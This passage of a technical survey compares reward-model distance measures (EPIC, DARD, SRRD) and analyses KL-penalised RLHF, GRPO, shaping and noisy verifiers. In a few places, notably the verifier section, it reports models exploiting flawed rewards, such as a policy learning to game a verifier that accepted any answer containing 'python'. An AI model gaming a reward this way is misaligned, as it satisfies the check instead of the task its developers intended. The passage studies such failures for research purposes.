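The estimated distances are in the right order, but a reward that differs from the true reward only by shaping looks almost halfway to its opposite. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. This can't explain the last row, where the estimate is too low. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both the high and low estimates, since they weaken any correlation and move every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards.

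An estimated distance therefore means little by itself. A developer who measured a distance of 0.90 between a new reward and an old one couldn't tell whether the two differed at all. Measuring the distance between the old reward and a shaped copy of it would show how much of the 0.90 is noise.

### When most transitions are missing from the data

EPIC and DARD have a related problem when the data cover few transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of start and end cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) explains that the usual EPIC estimate adds up the available rewards for leaving a state but divides by the number there would be with full coverage. Missing rewards therefore count as zeros, and the estimate removes only part of the shaping.

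They demonstrated this with eight states, γ = 0.5 and a constant reward of 1, to which they added shaping with random potentials between −20 and 20. The canonical reward should be 0 whatever the potentials are. Over 1,000 random draws, its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

Their own distance, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages only over states that follow one another in the data. Let S₁ be the states that follow s', S₂ those that follow s, S₃ all starting states in the sample and S₄ the states that follow them. A first attempt at a canonical form is

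R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) ].

This removes the potentials of s and s' but leaves behind those of S₁ to S₄. SRRD cancels them with four more terms,

E[ γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) ],

where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂. The new terms bring in the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The last two terms still ask for some transitions that may be missing. They include every transition in the two terms before them, though, so at least part of what they need is usually in the data.

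Nyanhongo and colleagues also prove upper limits on the leftover shaping. The limit for SRRD is half the limit for DARD and a third of the limit for EPIC. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because their measure divides the leftover shaping by the number of terms in the canonical form. SRRD has eight terms and DARD has four, which alone accounts for a factor of two.

The experiments are better evidence. On 20 × 20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled two equivalent rewards and measured how close each distance came to zero. SRRD approached zero with much less data than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% however long it explored, and EPIC did barely better than a correlation of the raw rewards.

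Another experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward function, by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. Over 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. With game scores from StarCraft II, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. SRRD's advantage was usually smaller for rewards learned from demonstrations, which may differ in ways other than shaping.

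SRRD doesn't remove redistribution, and it takes more computation than EPIC. With 1,000 transitions to compare and 1,000 samples for the averages, EPIC needs on the order of a million operations, while SRRD and DARD need on the order of a billion. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their experiments because estimating a value function can take about as much work as training a policy, so STARC remains untested on data this sparse.

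## Comparing reward models when training has a KL penalty

EPIC, DARD and STARC distances don't change when a reward function is multiplied by a positive constant, but with a KL penalty and a fixed β, this scaling affects the aligned policy. A measure for fine-tuning should therefore depend on the reward's scale, but stay the same when a term that depends only on the prompt is added to the reward. The loss from training on the wrong reward meets both requirements and has a simple formula.

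### EPIC on single responses

When a response is a single action that ends the episode, no reward follows it, so the next-state term in EPIC's canonical form is zero. The other terms subtract the prompt's average reward and a constant, and the correlation ignores the constant. EPIC then correlates the two reward models' values of

r(x, y) − (average reward of responses to x).

Subtracting each prompt's average reward matters when there is more than one prompt. Suppose two prompts each have three equally common responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and a second reward model adds 5 to every reward for one of the prompts. Both models give the same aligned policy. Correlating the raw rewards gives a distance of 0.59, while subtracting each prompt's average first gives 0.

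The correlation also removes scale, so in the running example r = (0, 1, 2) and 2r are at distance 0, although their aligned policies differ at β = 1. The distance can therefore be smaller for a reward model that changes the aligned policy on more prompts. Doubling the rewards for one of the two prompts gives an EPIC distance of 0.16 from the original, but doubling them for both gives a distance of 0.

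### What the wrong reward costs

Suppose the true reward is r but the developer trains on r̂. Let J_r(π) be the expected true reward of a policy minus the KL penalty. The derivation of the aligned policy showed that, for each prompt,

J_r(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*_r),

where π*_r is the aligned policy for r. The best possible value is β log Z(x), so a developer who ends up with π*_r̂ instead loses

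J_r(π*_r) − J_r(π*_r̂) = β KL(π*_r̂ || π*_r).

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls this identity a standard fact. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves a version for multi-step tasks, which sums the KL divergences at the states the trained policy visits. The loss is in the same units as the reward and is zero exactly when r̂ and r differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

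To compute it, let Δ = r̂ − r. The log-ratio of the two aligned policies is Δ/β minus a constant for each prompt, which turns the loss into

E[Δ] under π*_r̂ − β log ( E[exp(Δ/β)] under π*_r ).

For r̂ = 2r and β = 1, Δ is r. The first term is 1.7641 and the second is 1.5855, so the loss is about 0.179. Training on the correct reward would raise the objective from 0.7 to 1.027, so doubling the rewards loses more than half of that gain.

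The policy trained on 2r earns more true reward than the aligned policy for r, 1.764 against 1.350. It scores worse because its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.915 instead of 0.323. The loss is therefore the right measure only for a developer who considers this drift harmful and has set β to reflect that. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) includes a related warning that a learning method with low regret on the penalised objective may not do as well on reward alone.

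### A variance formula for small differences

We can approximate the loss by moving from r to r̂ gradually, through the rewards r + tΔ with t going from 0 to 1. Let Var_t be the variance of Δ among responses to a prompt, under the aligned policy for r + tΔ. Differentiating the loss with respect to t gives t Var_t/β, so the full loss is

(1/β) ∫ t Var_t dt, with t from 0 to 1.

If Δ is small compared with β, the variance hardly changes along the way. The integral of t is 1/2, so the loss is approximately

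Var(r̂ − r) / (2β).

The variance is taken within each prompt, under the aligned policy for r, then averaged over prompts, so shifting rewards by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect it. Raising all rewards in the example by 10% causes a loss of 0.0028, and the approximation gives 0.0029. For doubled rewards, the approximation gives 0.293, well above the exact 0.179, because the variance shrinks as the policy concentrates on C.

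*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) subtracts an offset that depends only on the prompt from the difference between the two rewards, then bounds the loss by the average square of the result, divided by β. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar bound without the offset. This bound requires that the estimated reward, including a bonus for uncertainty, is never below the true one.

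Unlike EPIC, the exact loss isn't symmetric. If the true reward is 2r and the developer trains on r, the loss is 0.235, compared with 0.179 when the two are swapped. The exact loss also doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues use that inequality to compare many reward models with a stand-in that is easier to evaluate than the true reward. Adding the stand-in's distance from the true reward then gives an upper bound on each model's distance from it. The within-prompt standard deviation of r̂ − r satisfies the inequality, provided that every comparison uses the same policy to generate responses.

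### Estimating the loss from samples

The variance formula uses responses sampled from the aligned policy for r. A developer who has already trained a model on r and is considering switching to r̂ can sample from that model. Otherwise, the developer can sample from the reference policy and weight each response by exp(r/β). At β = 1 in the running example, 100 weighted samples give about as precise an estimate as 57 samples from the aligned policy. When β is small, nearly all the weight can fall on the one or two responses to each prompt with the highest reward under r, which makes the estimate unreliable.

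Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used samples in a closely related way in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They took models partway through training, sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the responses with an old and a new reward model. They then computed the covariance between Δ and features such as length and headers within each prompt. Under the same approximation as the variance formula, switching reward models should change the average of a feature f by Cov(f, Δ)/β. When f is Δ itself, this change is Var(Δ)/β, which is twice the loss.

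The covariances correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign in every starting model. With one fitted multiplier per feature, they explained 82% of the measured change in length and formatting after 200 training steps. But the fitted multipliers were between 41 and 49, while the formula gives 1/β = 200. Even in runs of 400 steps, the response levelled off at about half the size that 1/β implies. These runs didn't reach the policy that the loss formula describes, so the formula is better for judging which of two edits matters more than for predicting the size of the loss from either.

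Sixteen responses per prompt are enough to estimate the average variance of Δ across prompts well. If Δ is normally distributed, the estimated variance for one prompt has a typical error of 37%, but averaging over 200 similar prompts reduces this to about 3%. The sum of squares should be divided by 15, not 16, because the prompt's mean Δ comes from the same samples. Rare responses are a bigger problem, because a response with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of 16-response samples, however large its reward error is.

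The two reward models also have to be compared on the scale that training will use. Wang and colleagues standardised every reward model with the same mean and standard deviation, both for the comparison and for training. Standardising each model separately for the comparison, but not for training, would hide the difference in scale that changes the aligned policy.

### Fixed β or equal drift

A comparison of reward models should count differences in scale if the developer will keep β fixed when a new reward model replaces the old one, and the loss formula then applies as it stands. If the developer instead tunes β for each reward model until the trained policies have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, scale doesn't affect the trained policy. The same is true of Kallus's method, which limits the divergence instead of fixing β.

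This tuning nearly always has a unique answer. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the aligned policy's divergence from the reference never falls as 1/β rises. In the notation used here, the slope of this divergence in 1/β is 1/β times the variance of the reward under the aligned policy. Unless all responses to each prompt have equal rewards, the divergence keeps rising, so only one β gives any particular value.

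The table compares four changes to the rewards (0, 1, 2). EPIC uses the reference probabilities as weights. In the last column, β is tuned so that the divergence is 0.323, its value for the original rewards at β = 1. The loss in that column is the shortfall in true reward.

| New rewards for A, B, C | EPIC distance | Loss at β = 1 | Variance formula | Loss at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
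| 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.293 | 0 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.21 | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.100 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.59 | 0.222 | 0.229 | 0.219 |

At a fixed β, EPIC ranks the changes in the wrong order. It assigns a distance of zero to doubling the reward and a positive distance to raising B's reward, although doubling causes almost twice as much loss. At equal KL, EPIC ranks the four changes correctly, but its distances still don't equal the losses.

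Tuning a single β can't correct for a reward scale that differs between prompts. Suppose the reward model doubles the rewards for only one of two prompts like the one in the example. At β = 1, the average loss is 0.089. Raising β to about 1.54 restores the average divergence to 0.323, but a loss of about 0.03 remains because the policy moves too far on the prompt with doubled rewards and not far enough on the other.

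Many developers normalise rewards instead. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², and they normalise reward models before comparing them. Normalising removes differences in overall scale but doesn't guarantee equal drift. If we rescale the rewards (0, 1.9, 2) to have the same standard deviation as (0, 1, 2) under the reference policy, the aligned policy at β = 1 has a divergence of only 0.23.

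### Ranking accuracy and best-of-n

Benchmarks for reward models usually report ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model gives the preferred response the highest score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so order-preserving transformations don't change it. If the true rewards are (0, 1, 2), then the rewards (5, 6, 7), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 1.9, 2) all have perfect accuracy, but at β = 1 they lead to losses of 0, 0.179 and 0.098 respectively.

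Best-of-n selection, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, depends only on how the reward function orders the responses. With n = 2 in the running example, all three reward functions above select A with probability 0.25, B with probability 0.39 and C with probability 0.36. The rewards (1, 0, 2), which rank A above B, change these probabilities to 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version that chooses among the n responses at random, favouring high scores to a degree set by a temperature. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit in which the highest-scoring response is always chosen. Otherwise, the gaps between scores also affect the choice, so a transformation that preserves their order can still change the result.

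*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argued in 2024 that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the best response unchanged. It lists sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits as uses. The claim holds for best-of-n, and for training without a KL penalty if training finds the best policy. It also holds for keeping the top 30% of a data set if the order is right across prompts as well as within them. It fails for the aligned policy at a fixed β and, with three or more reward levels, usually fails even after tuning β. It also fails when a developer adds several rewards together or averages noisy ones.

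The same paper proposes training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. If the opponents come from the reference policy and people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a perfect classifier would give log-odds of −0.60, 0.28 and 1.15 for A, B and C. These are in the right order, but the gap between A and C has shrunk from 2 to 1.75. The smaller gap doesn't affect best-of-n, but under a KL penalty it acts much like a slightly higher β.

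Learning the order from people's choices is also harder than the argument may suggest. The paper proves that a model that nearly always agrees with the annotators will also nearly always agree with the true order, but only under strict conditions. With one choice of the theorem's constants, guaranteeing 91% agreement with the true order requires the model to match the annotators on 99.95% of pairs and the annotators to be right at least 99.5% of the time on every pair. In the paper's illustration of annotation quality, annotators label 67% to 84% of pairs correctly.

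### How well benchmark scores predict trained models

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this division between uses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark where most categories require picking the one correct response out of four. They then used each model to choose among 16 responses to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

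The score predicted training results much less precisely. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models, with β = 0.05. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Order-blindness can't explain those failures, since the same reward models worked well for best-of-n.

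Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link between accuracy and improvement. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and measured improvement using another reward model as the ground truth. The rank correlation was below 0.4 and in some settings negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts. They also tried a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training will make such a response less likely anyway. This version usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

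Some of the gap comes from what the reward model responds to. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that act as judges and explain their choices. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. A policy trained with one judge kept improving, but a policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the judge that led to the collapse gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge.

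Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated only weakly to moderately with the trained policy's performance (0.22 to 0.38). The share of cases in which a judge got both the choice and the reasons right correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These higher correlations may not hold for other judges, because the study compared only a few and some were trained specifically to give better reasons.

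Using best-of-n doesn't guarantee a strong correlation between benchmark and downstream rankings either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. The ranking of reward models on this benchmark had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, and two older benchmarks did worse on both. Best-of-n depends on how well a reward model ranks the responses that a policy generates, which may differ from how well it ranks the benchmark's responses.

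Accuracy also doesn't measure how fast a policy learns. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce.

### Low error on the data, large loss in training

A measure that includes the gaps, such as the mean squared error of the reward, can still mislead if the data come from the wrong distribution. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., ICML 2025) argues that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret, even with regularisation.

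A small example shows how this happens under a KL penalty. Suppose a response D has probability 0.0001 under the reference policy, which also supplied the training data. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. Every other response has a true reward of 0.5, which the reward model predicts exactly. The mean squared error is 0.0001.

| β | Probability of D after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|
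| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.63 |

The formula for the aligned policy multiplies the odds of D by exp(0.5/β), which is 1.6 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. The reward model and its error are the same in all three rows. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the policy from one that almost never gives the worst response to one that gives it most of the time.

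Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows when low error is enough. For any policy, the objective computed with the learned reward differs from the true objective by at most

C × √(mean squared error on the training data).

The coverage coefficient C is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in the data. It is 1 if the policy produces the same responses as the data and grows as the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. If the policy can produce a response that the data could never contain, the bound doesn't apply. A change in the mix of prompts can also raise C.

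Applying the bound to both aligned policies limits the loss to the sum of their two coefficients times the root mean squared error. If the data come from the reference policy, the prompts stay the same and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps each coefficient below exp(1/(2β)). A small enough error then guarantees a small loss, but how small it must be depends heavily on β. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the mean squared error has to be below about 0.0009 at β = 1 and about 0.0000001 at β = 0.1. These are worst-case figures. A reward model can do well with a much larger error if its errors fall on responses that the policy avoids.

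## What training algorithms add and remove

The results so far describe the policy that maximises an objective. A training run takes a limited number of noisy steps and may never reach that policy. The algorithm may also process the rewards in a way that changes the objective. As a result, some changes to a reward alter the aligned policy but don't affect a training run, and training can progress at very different speeds under two rewards with the same optimum.

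### How GRPO processes rewards

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of G responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a developer replaces r(x, y) with a(x)r(x, y) + b(x), where a(x) is positive and both a(x) and b(x) can differ between prompts. Subtracting the mean removes b(x), and dividing by the standard deviation removes a(x), so the advantages stay the same. Training code usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, so the invariance is slightly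 inexact when the rewards in a group are almost equal.

Changing a program's grades from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 therefore has no effect on GRPO, although the same change raised the aligned policy's share of correct answers from 40% to 65% in an earlier example.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that with groups of two responses, any change that keeps the order of the rewards leaves training exactly as it was. The two rewards are equally far from their mean, and that distance is also their standard deviation, so the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. In larger groups, the gaps between rewards matter again. A group containing A, B and C once each has advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 under the rewards (0, 1, 2), but −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76 under (0, 1.9, 2).

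Dividing by the standard deviation also removes an invariance. Random errors that average to zero for each response don't affect the aligned policy, but they can affect GRPO. For example, the earlier noisy grader gives C either 0 or 4 instead of always 2. In groups of two, C beats B only half the time, so the two look equally good when compared directly. But B always beats A, while C beats A only half the time and otherwise ties, so GRPO favours B.

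### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun worked out GRPO's stationary policies, at which further updates cause no change on average. They left out clipping, which limits the size of each update. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, their condition simplifies to

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − a(y)/β),

where a(y) is the average advantage of response y when the rest of the group comes from π. The aligned policy instead multiplies π_ref by an exponential of the reward.

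Part of the difference comes from GRPO's penalty term, which correctly estimates KL(π || π_ref) for fresh samples but has the gradient of KL(π_ref || π), with the two policies swapped. The swapped divergence is large when the policy stops producing responses that the reference policy produces, but it increases only slightly when a rare response becomes common.

For example, suppose the only correct answer has a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. At β = 0.04, a common default, raising the correct answer's probability to 96% adds about 0.13 to the swapped penalty and 2.6 to the usual one. The stationary policy for groups of two gives this answer a probability of at least 96%, while the aligned policy almost never produces it. In practice, GRPO wouldn't learn the answer either, because it would never appear in a sample.

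The table applies both formulas to the running example at β = 1, listing the probabilities of A, B and C.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Aligned policy | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.293, 0.260, 0.447 | 0.172, 0.186, 0.642 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.801 | 0.293, 0.260, 0.447 | 0.172, 0.186, 0.642 |
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 0.126, 0.504, 0.371 | 0.293, 0.260, 0.447 | 0.147, 0.459, 0.394 |
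| 0, 1, and either 0 or 4 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.320, 0.441, 0.238 | 0.288, 0.274, 0.438 |

### Dropping the standard deviation

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With this change, the scale of the rewards matters again, and noise that averages to zero no longer shifts the average update. Vojnovic and Yun show that if the penalty also has the correct gradient, the stationary policy takes the same exponential form as the aligned policy.

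One small distortion remains, because each response counts towards the mean that the algorithm subtracts from it. This shrinks the average advantage by a factor of 1 − 1/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, note that the learning rate can absorb this factor. But if the loss has a separate KL penalty, the learning rate scales that too, so the smaller advantage acts like a larger β. The effective β is twice the nominal one for groups of two and 14% higher for groups of eight.

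Liu and colleagues assumed β = 0 and dropped the division for a different reason. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all responses get right or nearly all get wrong, because the standard deviation is small for those questions. Bay and Yearick describe this effect exactly for pass/fail rewards. If p is the probability of a correct answer to a question, Dr. GRPO performs gradient ascent on the average of p over questions, while GRPO with large groups performs it on the average of 2 arcsin √p.

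Both averages are highest when every answer is correct, so an unconstrained policy would have the same optimum under either. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so improving on one prompt may make it worse on another. Raising p from 5% to 10% on a hard prompt adds 0.19 to GRPO's objective, and lowering p from 50% to 42% on another subtracts 0.16. Together, these changes increase the objective even though they lower average accuracy.

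Small groups weaken this preference for hard prompts. With eight responses and p = 5%, all the answers are wrong 66% of the time, so there is nothing to compare and no update. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong.

In some tasks, the differences in scale between prompts carry important information. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a route planner for self-driving cars. Nearly 80% of its groups contained no safety violations, so their rewards differed mainly in factors such as comfort. Dividing by the standard deviation made these small differences count about as much as the difference between a safe route and a crash. They divided by one fixed constant instead, which kept the larger gaps large. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, *How Does RL Post-training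 Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation generally lowered final performance.

Dr. GRPO also removes a bias towards length. The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so it penalizes each token of a 500-token wrong answer one-fifth as much as each token of a 100-token wrong answer. This favors long wrong answers over short ones, although the reward function doesn't depend on length. Liu and colleagues found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO.

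### Low variance slows training

Two reward functions can have the same optimum and still take very different amounts of time to reach it. Razin and colleagues studied training by small gradient steps and asked how long it takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. They proved that this time is at least a constant times

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is that of the reward model's scores for responses from the starting policy, averaged over training prompts. Dividing all scores by 100 cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000 and raises this lower bound about 22-fold.

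The gradient is small when likely responses have nearly equal scores, because it depends on the differences between those scores. Razin and colleagues prove that low variance in the scores also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly as the policy changes.

Razin and colleagues proved that, for policies that can adjust each response's probability separately, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be fast with a reward model that gets almost every ranking wrong, provided that it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

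In one experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained with seven rewards normalised to a common scale. One was the true reward, a high-quality reward model. Another kept the true reward's ranking but squeezed its scores together, which lowered the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The other five were ordinary learned models, with variances from 0.314 to 0.630, that ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward more slowly than training on the learned models did, even though the squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did.

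After one epoch, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall.

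Variance also depends on the policy. In a second experiment, with policies of up to about 3 billion parameters and public reward models of up to 8 billion, the best reward model depended on the starting policy. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its score the most but didn't produce the highest true reward.

A higher learning rate or GRPO's division by the standard deviation can compensate for rewards that are uniformly too small. Neither fully solves the problem when a reward model separates only rare responses. GRPO amplifies any small reward differences within a group, including those that are only noise.

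### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimum alone, so its practical value lies in how it changes learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simple description of this for Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate of Q(s, a) and corrects it after each step by a fraction of the error

reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a).

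Suppose one learner receives shaping bonuses and another doesn't, but the second starts with Φ(s) added to each of its Q-values. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections. For example, suppose the robot first turns right from the junction, where the potential is 4, into the second room, where it is 10, and γ = 0.9. The shaped learner starts from zero and receives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so its error is 5. The other learner receives no reward, but its initial Q-values give the same error, 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5.

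The same cancellation happens at every step, so the two sets of Q-values always differ by Φ(s). This amount is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect any rule that chooses actions by comparing Q-values. That includes the most common rules, such as usually taking the action with the highest Q-value and otherwise taking a random one.

Shaping can therefore slow learning just as bad starting values can. Wiewiora notes that in some tasks with a goal, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. The time grows only polynomially if the values are high enough and the environment has no randomness.

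*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict and notes that shaping can provably speed up learners that build a model of their environment. The equivalence also fails when potentials change during training, although the optimal policy stays the same.

Müller and Kudenko used the equivalence to improve shaping. If all Q-values start at q, the first update to an action's Q-value raises it only when the action's reward exceeds (1 − γ)q. With γ = 0.95 and q = 1, that threshold is 0.05, so the first update lowers the Q-value of a helpful move whose only reward is a bonus of 0.03. Subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to each step's bonus except the last, so a developer can choose b to offset the starting values.

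One experiment used a grid world with a reward only at the goal and tested starting values of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting value, only the matching shift let the agent learn the best route within 250,000 steps, although every shift had the same optimum. In a second version, each step had a reward of −1. Correcting for that reward required large negative potentials, which created a large bonus wherever an episode ended. Some runs kept returning to a place where a time limit had stopped an earlier episode, instead of looking for the goal.

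Shaping has even less effect on the usual form of GRPO, which computes one advantage from a response's total reward and gives it to every token. Correct shaping adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean. The shaping bonus can't speed up learning unless the algorithm assigns credit to individual tokens or steps.

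### Resetting the reference policy

In theory, resetting the reference policy k times leads to the same optimal policy as one run with a penalty of β/k. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting gave a higher true reward when the task was summarising Reddit posts and a separate reward model was used as a proxy for the true reward. The table shows how often that model rated the trained policy's summaries higher than reference summaries.

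| Starting model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, repeated resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Lowering β in stages to match the resets, while keeping the original reference, helped but didn't close the gap. The paper's explanation is that training between resets settles in flatter regions, where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the reward and the reward model tends to be more accurate. Measured sharpness and reward model error both fell during each stage. On a second task, AlpacaFarm, resets gave win rates of 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for an ordinary penalty, so the advantage isn't general.

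The two methods may not have had exactly the same optimum either. In the experiments, the penalty was part of the loss and was computed with a software library's standard estimate. If this was GRPO's usual penalty, the exponential formula doesn't apply, and rounds separated by resets are no longer equivalent to one round with a smaller β. In the running example, with large groups and no division by the standard deviation, two rounds at β = 2 would lead to (0.195, 0.247, 0.558) and one round at β = 1 to (0.212, 0.222, 0.566). That difference is too small to explain the win rates by itself.

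### Verifiers that make mistakes

Many developers now train models with a verifier, a program that marks each answer as right or wrong. Verifiers make errors, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the consequences. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability FP and rejects a correct one with probability FN, whatever else the answer contains. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average mark is

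FP + J × r, with J = 1 − FP − FN.

If a verifier has a fixed false positive rate FP and false negative rate FN, it turns a correctness reward r of 0 or 1 into an expected reward of FP + J·r, where J = 1 − FP − FN. This is a positive affine map as long as J is above zero. Without a KL penalty, such errors leave the policy ordering unchanged. With a KL penalty of weight β, they have the same effect as raising β to β/J. For a reference policy that is right 20% of the time and β = 1, a verifier with FP = 10% and FN = 30% lowers the aligned policy's accuracy from 40% to 31%.

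GRPO doesn't cancel J, because the verifier flips individual marks and only their average is an affine function of the true reward. In large groups where 20% of answers are correct, the same errors reduce the average advantage gap between right and wrong answers from 2.5 to 1.45.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO without a penalty and predicts that random errors mostly slow learning when J is positive but make the policy worse when J is negative. Its experiments on programming tasks reproduced this change at J = 0. Gupta and Joshi report that scores in these experiments also differed by type of error at the same J. At J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without errors.

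In another study they review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500 after training with the marks reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct marks. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

Errors that depend on the wording of a response are more dangerous, because they change which responses have the highest average reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Natural errors don't always become more frequent during training either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with software tests that missed some bugs and found no growth in wrongly accepted programs, although nearly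 half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

### Training on random rewards

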